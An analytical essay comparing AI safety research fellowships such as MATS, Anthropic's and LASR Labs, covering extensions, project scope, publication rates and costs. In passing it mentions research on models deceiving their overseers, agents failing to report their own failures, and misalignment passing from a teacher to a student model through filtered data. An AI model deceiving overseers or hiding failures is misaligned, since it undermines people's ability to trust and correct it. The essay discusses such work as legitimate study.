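It is hardest to measure what similar people would have achieved without MATS. In summer 2023, 50 percent of fellows said they might otherwise have done independent research, 46 percent that they might have studied on their own and 41 percent that they might have worked at a tech company (they could choose several answers). In the winter 2023–24 survey, 24 percent of fellows expected that they would otherwise have done alignment research without a mentor, and 13 percent with one. A good share of fellows would therefore have done some research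 anyway, and some of their papers would exist without the program. All seventeen summer fellows who compared the program with their alternative thought they would have spent the time less usefully without it, eight of them much less, but they had chosen both to join the program and to answer an optional survey.

Applicants whom MATS nearly accepted would make a better comparison group. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 applicants. It could follow both groups for two years and compare people whom the same stream had ranked close together. Some waitlisted applicants would join other fellowships, so the study would measure the advantage of MATS over the next best option, which is what an applicant or funder wants to know. MATS would also need to ask everyone at the start which question they most wanted to answer. Otherwise it would learn who had published more,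 but not whether the program had made them more or less likely to pursue that question.

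## Whether extensions lead to larger projects

Most MATS fellows now receive an extension of at least six months, more than twice the length of the main term. Suppose the fellow with the lie detector gets one. She could finish the same project, running the experiments she had no time for and turning her poster into a paper. She could enlarge the project, building situations in which a model gains from lying without being told to and testing her detector on those lies. Or, if she had counted on the extension from the start, she could have chosen a larger project in week two and gone straight to studying whether models deceive their overseers.

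Finishing a project makes the research more reliable and easier for other people to use, but it doesn't broaden the research question. A program could help every fellow finish and still produce only small projects, so a high publication rate after an extension is weak evidence that fellows are taking on larger ones.

### How fellows get an extension

In spring 2024, MATS accepted fellows into the extension if they had their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside funding. Alumni and contractors graded the plans. The funding usually came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, and MATS also treated a grant as an outside opinion on the research.

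Getting a grant seems to have mattered most to whether a fellow could continue. Of the winter 2023–24 fellows, 42 applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for the extension and 30 got funding. Another five already had a grant they could use, so 35 had money, and MATS accepted 36 into the extension. Desks in London were also invoiced individually. The funded and accepted groups may not match exactly, but a fellow whose project didn't appeal to a grantmaker had little chance of continuing.

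For winter 2024–25, MATS still planned an extension of about four months. By January 2026, it offered fully funded extensions of 6 to 12 months. It based extension decisions on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the main-term milestones, which have traditionally been the research plan and the symposium poster.

For autumn 2026, MATS offers six months by default, and fellows can later apply for another six. It pays $7,680 a month for stipend and housing and $8,000 a month for compute, about $94,000 over six months. It also describes admission a little differently, as based on the mentor's evaluation and a review of the fellow's proposed research.

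MATS reports the chance of getting an extension in several ways, which are easy to confuse.

| When reported | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 72 percent | The 50 fellows who applied |
| January 2026 | About 75 percent | All fellows |
| For autumn 2026 and winter 2027 | About 80 percent | Fellows who applied, in recent cohorts |
| May 2026 | "Over 80%" | "Fellows" |

The share of all fellows who continue is the best measure for comparison over time. In spring 2024, 36 of the 63 winter fellows (57 percent) continued, and in January 2026 MATS put the share at about 75 percent. The acceptance rate rose less, from 72 percent to the 80 percent MATS now gives. If both recent figures describe the same cohorts, about 94 percent of fellows now apply, compared with 79 percent in 2024. Fellows probably apply more often because they no longer have to find their own funding, but the recent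 figures are too rough to be sure.

MATS claims that over 80 percent of fellows receive an extension, which doesn't fit well with the other figures. If only about 80 percent of applicants succeed, the share of all fellows who receive an extension can't be higher than that. The MATS figure most likely also refers to applicants, or comes from an unusually successful cohort.

By any of these figures, much of the research at MATS now happens after the symposium. In January 2026, MATS estimated that the extension makes up about 60 percent of fellows' total time in the program. This is consistent with a twelve-week term, since the extension would account for 62 percent of the total if three-quarters of fellows stayed for 26 more weeks.

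### What fellows did with four more months

The only detailed evidence on what fellows do with an extension comes from spring 2024, when 36 fellows continued from 1 April to 25 July. MATS surveyed them near the end and got 16 responses, mostly from people at the London office. It then surveyed and interviewed 18 fellows about five months after the program. Each set of answers covers at most half the cohort.

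Almost all the fellows had continued because they were excited about their research. They generally felt they had only begun to build momentum in the ten-week main term and were far from having publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only part of the program in which they produced work outsiders could judge.

They also said that in the main term they had learned how people in AI safety think, encountered many new ideas and started a project. In the extension they finished their experiments and wrote papers, with fewer events to interrupt them. Most liked the change from exploring to carrying out a plan.

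About 75 percent published something, but MATS gives conflicting accounts of how many passed peer review. Its summary says 57 percent of those who published had work accepted to a conference, while the main text says 57 percent of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. If the 75 percent refers to all 36 fellows, about 15 people had a peer-reviewed paper according to the summary, and about 21 according to the main text.

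Either number would be a good result for fellows who had mostly left the main term without publishable findings. Either would also be expected if fellows were finishing work they had already started, which is largely what MATS designed the extension for. MATS didn't report in its review whether anyone's research question had grown.

Fellows were evenly divided on whether their output fell below, met or exceeded their original goals. This is hard to interpret without knowing the goals, since a fellow who attempted something much harder might fall short and still produce better work than one who planned one workshop paper and wrote two. But the split suggests that four extra months weren't enough for everyone to do what they had planned, even though nobody left early.

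MATS also had no comparison group. Thirteen of the winter fellows didn't apply for the extension, and 14 applied but didn't join the final 36. Some of them may have finished their projects anyway, in the evenings or in their next job. Following those 27 people would have given a rough idea of how many papers the extension added.

One fellow's account suggests that the extension could do more than help people finish. The fellow called it the most valuable part of MATS because its looser structure left more time to explore independently and to work with people from other streams. Such exploration could lead to a larger question, or equally to several more small ones.

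A fellow who attempts something larger in the extension also has less help. Mentors met with fellows less often than in the main term, and alumni advised future fellows to plan for a mentor who might be absent. Research managers became more useful, partly because they filled this gap. They can keep a project on schedule, but a newcomer who moves to a harder question mostly needs someone who knows the subject well enough to say which parts are hopeless. Some fellows also felt isolated or had trouble staying motivated.

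### Projects that grew

The survey didn't ask whether fellows enlarged their questions, though individual projects could show this. In most of the well-documented cases, fellows seem to have used the extension to finish the project they had started. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, fellows who stay on to complete a project from the Anthropic stream usually become first or joint first author of a paper.

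Boyd Kane's winter 2026 project is harder to classify as finishing or enlarging. After the main term, he and his coauthor submitted their paper to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, Kane wrote that he would use the rest of the extension to add some stronger results to the paper and then look for a job. Stronger results make the project somewhat larger, but he was still working on the same paper.

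One fellow from the spring 2024 extension co-founded Decode Research, an organization that builds tools for interpretability research. That is more than most people could do in ten weeks, but MATS counted it as a career outcome and didn't explain how, if at all, the organization grew out of the fellow's main-term project.

The two summer 2025 fellows who co-wrote the AI Futures Model also moved on to a larger project, but they joined one instead of enlarging their own. It isn't clear whether an extension paid for their time.

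The work on steering vectors is a better example of a question that grew, though across cohorts. Winter 2022–23 fellows worked on a small network that had learned to solve mazes, and found they could change where it went by altering its internal activity. The award-winning paper by a summer 2023 fellow then used a similar method on Llama 2, a language model much larger than the maze network. A third project could have tested whether such methods still work when a model has an incentive to resist them. A question can grow this way without any fellow staying for a year, if the next one can start from a finished piece of work.

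Whether an extension leads to a larger project depends on people knowing about each other. In its review of the spring 2024 extension, MATS described new fellows who had set out to extend an earlier fellow's research, though nobody had introduced them to that fellow at the start. An early conversation could have saved them several weeks. MATS thought a research manager who had worked on both projects could make such introductions, but that making them across whole cohorts would be difficult.

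More time can also mean more projects. MATS expects most fellows at the Alignment Research Center to work on several, some with more than one mentor. This is sensible in a theory stream, because a fellow whose problem turns out to be unworkable still has others. A fellow who stays for 36 weeks may therefore not spend all of them on one large question.

There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a fellow choosing a larger project in the first few weeks because of the extension. Kane's team might be one, since five weeks of exploration are easier to justify when most fellows get another six months. But Kane attributes the long search to his mentors' approach, and describes the extension mainly as extra time to find a suitable job.

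MATS could look for this effect in research plans it already has. A fellow writing a plan in early 2024 couldn't count on four more months, because she had to persuade a grantmaker to pay for them. A fellow in 2026 could be fairly confident of six more. If fellows choose larger projects when they expect more time, the recent plans should contain more work that continues past the symposium. The comparison would be imperfect, because a longer main term, bigger compute budgets and coding agents also make larger projects possible.

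### How much an extension should change the choice

The two example projects suggest how strong this effect could be. In a ten-week term, the 16-week project on deception has to be worth 4.9 times as much as the six-week lie detector, if unfinished work is worth nothing.

Even a fairly short extension removes most of the difference in risk between the lie detector and the larger project. A six-month extension after a ten-week main term makes 36 weeks in all. With 36 in place of 10, the same formula gives the lie detector a chance of more than 0.99 of finishing and the larger project a chance of 0.95. If the extension is certain, the larger project therefore has to be worth only about 1.1 times as much as the lie detector. This ratio would be about 1.2 with the four-month extension of 2024 and almost exactly 1 with the twelve-month version.

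But the fellow chooses her project around week two and hears about the extension only near the end of the term. If *p* is her chance of getting it, her chance of finishing a project is

*p* × (chance within 36 weeks) + (1 − *p*) × (chance within 10 weeks)

The table shows how the required value changes with her chance of an extension.

| Chance of an extension | Chance of finishing the lie detector | Chance of finishing the larger project | How many times as valuable the larger project must be |
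|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.9 |
| Certain for both | Above 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 75 percent for both | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 90 percent for the lie detector, 50 percent for the larger project | 0.98 | 0.56 | 1.8 |

These ratios leave out what a fellow could do with the time left over. Someone who finishes the lie detector in six weeks has 30 weeks for other work, which might be enough for four or five more projects of the same size. A fellow who would use the time that way should, like a researcher in a permanent job, still want the larger project to be worth about 2.7 times as much. The extension can remove the extra pressure from the deadline, but weeks spent on the larger project still can't be spent on other projects.

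#### Judging the extension on early results

The last row of the table reflects that the two projects may have different chances of an extension. Reviewers see what a fellow has produced by the end of the main term. By then the lie detector will probably be finished, with a clear number on the poster, while the larger project will probably consist of some test situations and a few uncertain results. The 90 and 50 percent figures are invented but consistent with what MATS reports. If three-quarters of applicants had small projects and a quarter had large ones, the overall acceptance rate would be exactly 80 percent.

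In the extreme case, if reviewers accepted only fellows who had already finished, the required ratio would return to 4.9, because nobody who needed the extra weeks to finish would get them. The relevant figure for the choice in week two is the chance that a fellow with incomplete work gets an extension, and MATS doesn't publish it.

Double-blind review stops reviewers from favoring people they know or fellows with famous mentors. But they also can't use what they might know about a fellow, such as how well she handled setbacks, so they have to rely more on the plan and the poster.

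The mentor's endorsement helps correct for this, because the mentor has followed the project for ten weeks. Reviewing the fellow's proposed research, as MATS describes for autumn 2026, should also help, because the larger project may have a more interesting next step than a finished lie detector. For winter 2027, MATS says that fellows need "a strong research project" and an endorsement. The quoted phrase could refer to the work already done, the work ahead or both, so it's hard to say whether the rules have really changed.

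The 2024 rules may have favored small projects more than the current rules do, even though they let fellows explain their plans to a grantmaker. A fellow then had to convince her mentor, the people grading her plan and a funder, any of whom could prefer visible results. MATS now funds everyone it accepts for an extension. A fellow with a hard question and few results so far probably has better odds than she would have had in 2024, but there are no separate acceptance rates for large and small projects to confirm this.

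#### Deadlines inside the extension

MATS found that two submission deadlines in spring 2024 became important milestones for fellows in the extension and shaped how they approached their work. The NeurIPS deadline fell on 22 May, and the deadline for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability came a week later. MATS concluded that many fellows would benefit from planning their projects around such deadlines, and it considered adding them to the program as soft milestones.

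The NeurIPS deadline came about seven weeks into the extension, so a fellow aiming for it had roughly 17 weeks from the start of the main term, not 26. In 17 weeks, she has a 0.98 chance of finishing the lie detector and a 0.55 chance of finishing the larger project, so the larger project has to be worth 1.8 times as much to be the better choice. The ratio happens to be the same in the table's case with unequal chances of an extension, although here she is certain to get one.

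A fellow whose larger project isn't ready for a conference deadline in May can always submit to a later conference. Deadlines also help people who would otherwise keep polishing the same experiment, and some of the 2024 fellows asked for more of them. If the fellow leaves out a difficult part of the question to meet the May deadline and returns to it in June, she loses very little. If she starts a new paper instead, the deadline has reduced the scope of her project much as the symposium would have.

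Fellows also spend part of the extension looking for work. Almost all the fellows who answered the 2024 survey wanted to join an existing safety organization, and many worried that they lacked the research experience to get in. Of the 18 people in the follow-up, three were unemployed five months after the program. Kane calls the extension the perfect time to look for a job and says MATS is very happy for fellows to leave early if they find one.

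The lost time alone makes little difference to the choice. If the fellow spent a quarter of a six-month extension on applications, the larger project would still need to be worth only about 1.1 times as much as the lie detector. The need to impress employers is a bigger problem, because she may want a paper on her résumé before she applies, which gives her a reason to finish something small in the first two or three months.

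With a longer deadline, the same difficulty arises for longer projects. If a third project had a median length of 40 weeks, with the same spread as the others, it would have to be worth about 300 times as much as the lie detector in a ten-week term. With a guaranteed six-month extension, the ratio falls to 2.4, which is still a disadvantage. With twelve months, it falls to 1.2.

Under the autumn 2026 rules, however, a fellow gets the second six months only if she applies again. If her project takes 40 weeks, she will be about 36 weeks in when the first six months end, with most of the work done but possibly no main result. If MATS wants fellows to attempt projects of that length, it matters a great deal whether good progress on an unfinished project counts in the second decision.

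## How other fellowships set length and output

Since 2023, every main term at MATS has lasted between eight and twelve weeks, so its results can't show which projects fellows would choose if they were sure of a much longer term, worked in teams or had to submit a paper. Anthropic, by contrast, gives its fellows four months, and OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot program of nearly five months. LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) puts its fellows in teams that each write a paper. At AI Safety Camp, a three-month online program, people join a project that someone else has proposed.

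| Program | Dates | Working time | Who proposes the project | Expected output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 28 Sep–4 Dec 2026 | Full-time | Depends on the stream | Research plan, poster or talk | MATS, autumn 2026 call |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Four months from January 2027 | Full-time | Mentors pitch, fellows choose and shape | Public output, such as a paper | Anthropic, current call |
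| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 14 Sep 2026–5 Feb 2027 | Full-time | Unspecified | Substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset | OpenAI, April 2026 |
| LASR Labs | 11 Jan–9 Apr 2027 | Full-time, teams of 3–4 | LASR presents a handful, fellows state preferences | Paper | LASR Labs, winter 2027 call |
| AI Safety Camp | 12 Jan–19 Apr 2026 | Part-time, in teams | Project leads | Final presentation | AI Safety Camp, 2026 calendar |

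### Four or five months

For its program's 2025 pilot, Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months and hoped each would finish a paper as first or joint first author. The program now lasts four months and has a looser target of public outputs, such as a paper.

The invented odds for the fellow with the lie detector give a rough idea of how much program length matters. If unfinished work earns no credit, her larger project has to be worth 4.9 times as much as the smaller one to justify choosing it in a ten-week term. That falls to about 1.8 times over Anthropic's four months, about 1.4 over the 21 weeks of OpenAI's program, and about 1.2 over six months.

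Anthropic's guaranteed four months isn't clearly better for large projects than ten weeks at MATS with a good chance of an extension. At MATS, the ratio was 1.3 when both projects were equally likely to earn a fellow an extension. It rose to 1.8, the same as for Anthropic's program, when unfinished work hurt her chances. The main advantage of Anthropic's program is that she knows how long she has when she chooses a project.

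Anthropic and OpenAI both limit which questions their fellows can study, and a longer fellowship wouldn't remove those limits. Anthropic told applicants for its May and July 2026 cohorts that they would mostly use outside infrastructure, such as open-source models and public APIs. OpenAI's fellows have no access to its internal systems. A fellow who wants to know whether a company's unreleased model deceives its testers would have to study a public model and hope that the two behave alike.

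Fellows may also hope for a job. Anthropic told the same applicants that strong performance might show a fellow would be a good fit for the company, and it now reports that over 35 percent of past fellows have joined. A fellow who wants to be hired still has a reason to prefer a project that will look finished after four months.

#### Anthropic's two publication rates

Anthropic also told those applicants that over 80 percent of fellows in its previous cohorts had produced papers. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives that rate for only the first cohort, when the program lasted six months. In a group of 10 to 15, more than 80 percent could be as few as nine people.

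The current figure is lower but covers many more people. Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65 percent of them, or at least 130 people, have published work from their fellowship.

This doesn't show that the shorter program is less productive. Fellows who began a four-month term in July 2026 wouldn't finish until about November, and Anthropic may already count them among the 200. The two figures also measure different things, because a fellow can produce a paper that isn't published yet, or publish something other than a paper. Anthropic's examples of published work include an open-source method for tracing the steps a model takes to reach an answer.

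#### A clean problem that went further

*Subliminal Learning*, a project from Anthropic's program, addressed a serious risk with a small experiment. The fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le, working with several others, studied whether a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. They had a "teacher" model that favored owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student came to favor owls as well.

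Owls are a convenient stand-in, much like the French in Krishna Patel's MATS project. But Cloud, Le and colleagues also tested misalignment, the kind of trait that makes the effect dangerous, and found that it spread in the same way, even when the data was rigorously filtered. The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model, so developers know where to look for it.

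### What counts as finished

OpenAI's program has just begun, so it has no results yet. Dawan Africa's *OpenAI announces safety fellowship to advance AI alignment and robustness* quotes the company as expecting full-time work and a substantial output, usually a paper submission, a benchmark (a standard set of tests for comparing models) or a dataset.

A project can count as finished sooner if the program accepts datasets. If the fellow studying deception built her test situations but ran out of time to use them, she would not meet the requirement in a program that expects a paper, but OpenAI would presumably accept the situations as a dataset.

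If unfinished projects get half credit, her ten-week ratio falls to 1.6, slightly below the 1.8 for a four-month term without such credit. A program that wants fellows to attempt large questions could therefore achieve about as much by giving credit for useful parts as by paying for seven more weeks. But it might also get datasets nobody needs. The 500-question test of what an agent should do after a failure would count as a dataset even if it didn't predict what agents do.

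LASR has the strictest output requirement of these programs because every team works toward an academic paper. The paper can be a preprint, posted online without peer review, or a submission to a conference or a smaller workshop held alongside one. A team therefore has to finish and write up its research, but the paper doesn't have to pass peer review by the end of the term.

LASR settles the research question early. Fellows spend "week 0" learning about a handful of projects and criticizing them. They then state their preferences, LASR matches them into teams, and they spend the remaining 12 weeks on the research and the paper. Garrett and colleagues, who dropped two projects in their first three weeks at MATS, could have benefited from a similar list of projects. But LASR also argues that choosing the question is often the most important decision in a project, and that learning to judge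 projects can take many years. Fellows can compare a handful of projects in a week, but they probably can't tell in that time whether the best question is missing from the list.

LASR reports that its teams had three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, one of them selected for a talk, and won a best paper award at a 2025 workshop of ICML, another major machine learning conference. It also says that 90 percent of alumni from previous cohorts have gone on to work in AI safety or security. These figures come from LASR's own call for applications, which doesn't give the number of alumni behind the 90 percent.

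### Working in a team

A team can take on a question that one person would have to narrow. The full study of whether AI agents report their failures, with 4,800 runs across four kinds of work, was too large for one fellow. Four LASR fellows working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks have 1,920 hours between them. Each could take one kind of work, build its tasks and check its 1,200 records. The checking would take each fellow 100 hours, or two and a half weeks. They would also have to agree on what counts as an unreported failure, perhaps by first labeling the same 100 records and comparing answers, which would take each of them about eight hours.

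Most projects don't split so neatly, because one experiment often determines what the next one should be. But a team can help without being four times as fast. If the fellow studying deception worked alone for LASR's 13 weeks, her larger project would need to be worth about 2.8 times as much as the lie detector. If a team of four could do either project in half the time, 13 weeks would be equivalent to 26 for one person, and the ratio would fall to 1.2.

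#### A part-time team at AI Safety Camp

Part-time teams have far fewer hours than one would expect from their size. One AI Safety Camp team studied soft optimization, the idea that an AI system with an imperfectly specified goal should pursue it reasonably well but not to an extreme. At the extreme, a small difference between the stated goal and what people wanted can become very large.

A critic of the camp assumed that four people worked half-time for 12 weeks, and estimated that the project took 24 person-weeks plus some of the researcher Jeremy Gillen's time. A team member who had worked about ten hours a week thought 12 to 15 person-weeks was closer. That seems right, since four people working ten hours a week for 12 weeks put in 480 hours. That is 12 full-time weeks, only a fifth more than one MATS fellow works in ten weeks.

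The team produced an online post. The critic thought it was slightly below one of his own posts in quality and quantity. His post had taken nine person-weeks, and he didn't consider it quite good enough to publish formally. The team member pointed out that the team were beginners who had spent a lot of the time learning about the topic, and felt they had done fine.

Each member of a team has to do this kind of learning, even if they divide the experiments. If each of the four needed 40 hours of reading before they could contribute, the reading would take a third of the team's 480 hours. A weekly one-hour meeting would also take a tenth of each member's ten-hour week, compared with a fortieth of a full-time week. A team like this should probably plan a project no larger than one full-time fellow could do in a ten-week term.

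Participants in SPAR's remote program can work even fewer hours. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, they choose to work between 5 and 20 hours a week for three months, or about 65 to 260 hours in all. They can take on a larger question if their mentors continue the work with successive groups. In one SPAR project, the mentors planned to build on work they had begun with earlier participants by creating a benchmark of how well AI agents understand the situation they are operating in.

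### The dispute over AI Safety Camp's papers

In early 2024, AI Safety Camp's organizers announced that they had no money for a tenth edition, although the ninth had just started with 130 participants in 26 projects. In the discussion that followed, a critic suggested that funders might have good reasons not to support the camp, and cited its publication record as one of them.

He looked at the papers the organizers listed in their appeal for donations. All but two dated from 2021 or earlier. Of the two newer papers, one was in what he called a second-tier journal and the other was at a NeurIPS workshop, so neither had reached a top conference. He counted 52 participants in the previous camp and considered this a poor publication rate, since both the 2022 and 2023 cohorts had had time to publish.

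A former participant replied that the list contained only eight papers, going back to the first camp in 2018. That is about 1.5 papers a year up to 2021 and one a year in 2022 and 2023, and with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance. The former participant argued that if the early camps were good, as the critic had heard from colleagues, a low paper count was no evidence that the later ones were bad.

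The organizers objected to the measure itself. One said that most of the camp's value comes from the skills people gain, and that many alumni have publications that weren't on the list. The other, Remmelt Ellen, said the camp is for researchers still on the periphery of the field to learn by doing and find out whether the work suits them. The camp doesn't focus on getting papers into highly selective journals or conferences, so he saw the listed papers as a by-product. He accepted publications as a sanity check and said he would be concerned if papers, grants and jobs had all declined in later editions.

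#### Unusual people and unusual ideas

The first organizer also argued that a camp with a lower bar for admission than programs like MATS could still be worth running. The organizer doubted that only the most talented people matter and found it absurd to think that MATS never turns any of them away, noting that some people attend the camp and get into MATS later.

The camp applies the same reasoning to ideas. This organizer thought there was a significant chance that the solution to alignment is something nobody has thought of yet, and so accepted any project that had a reasonable plan and a theory of change and didn't carry too much risk of harm. Project leads don't have to be well known. For the 2026 camp, AI Safety Camp counted a year of a PhD or one earlier safety program as enough research experience, but required leads to spend at least ten hours a week on the project.

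This lets in questions that no established mentor would offer, and presumably more weak projects. A grantmaker who assessed an earlier round for the Long-Term Future Fund was excited about only a small fraction of its leads and recommended against funding it. But after a very brief look at the ninth camp's projects, the former participant thought they were no worse on average than those in his own year, which established mentors had proposed.

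The critic partly conceded, adding a note to his comment pointing readers to the reply about skills. He still thought conferences were useful for newcomers, who can meet experienced researchers there and get a sense of the field. He also saw peer review as a basic check that work is new and clearly explained. This is a fair point even for a training program, because beginners need someone to tell them when their work falls short.

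#### Counting careers instead

In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) estimated how many new researchers the camp had brought into the field, which is the outcome its organizers care about. They chose this measure because they thought a short program for newcomers was unlikely to change people's long-run productivity. The camp commissioned the study and Yagudin is a former participant, though Holton carried out the investigation independently.

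Of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, 21 had no publications on AI beforehand and at least one afterward, not counting their camp project or anything that followed from it. Excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left eight, or 7.9 percent of the 101, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of the 249 replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the rate would be 1.6 percent of all participants. Holton and Yagudin estimated the rate at 5 to 10 percent and the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

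The critic objected that a few researchers do most of the valuable work, so it would be better to add up the value of everything recent alumni had produced since the camp, though he didn't have time to do this himself. The organizer who had stressed skills agreed that these differences between researchers matter and pointed to some very successful alumni, but was less certain how they would have done without the camp.

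The paper count is a good reason not to fund the camp for its research output, which the organizers weren't promising anyway, but not to close a cheap training program. The camp's value as training depends mostly on those eight people and what they have done since, and Holton and Yagudin didn't try to judge the quality of anyone's research. The camp found a way to continue and scheduled its eleventh edition for January to April 2026.

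### Why output rates can't rank these programs

Anthropic's 65 percent and the camp's 21 percent are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts only work from the fellowship, while Holton and Yagudin deliberately excluded the camp project and everything that grew from it. The MATS publication records include any paper since the program, on any topic.

Team projects complicate the comparison further. If four people write one paper together, 100 percent of them have a publication, but if they work alone and only one finishes a paper, the rate is 25 percent. The program has produced one paper in both cases. A high rate in a team program may only mean that few teams fail completely.

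The programs also spend very different amounts on each person. Anthropic offered a stipend of $3,850 a week for 2026, or about $65,000 over four months, and compute at $15,000 a month adds $60,000. AI Safety Camp's organizers proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year on about 100 people, or $600 to $3,000 each. Even at $3,000 each, the camp could take about 40 people for the price of one Anthropic fellow. If one of those 40 wrote an important paper, the camp's publication rate would still look very low.

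The programs also start with different people. LASR has taken undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics. Anthropic doesn't require published papers, but it tests applicants' technical skills and looks for people who can already carry out research. The camp was designed partly for people whom more selective programs miss. Without knowing what these people would have published anyway, it's impossible to say how much of a program's publication rate is due to the program.

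Some people also attend several programs in turn. Holton sees MATS as a next step for many camp participants, so doesn't think the two programs' costs per researcher produced can be cleanly compared. Someone who discovers the field through the camp and first publishes at MATS raises MATS's publication rate, even if they would never have applied there without the camp.
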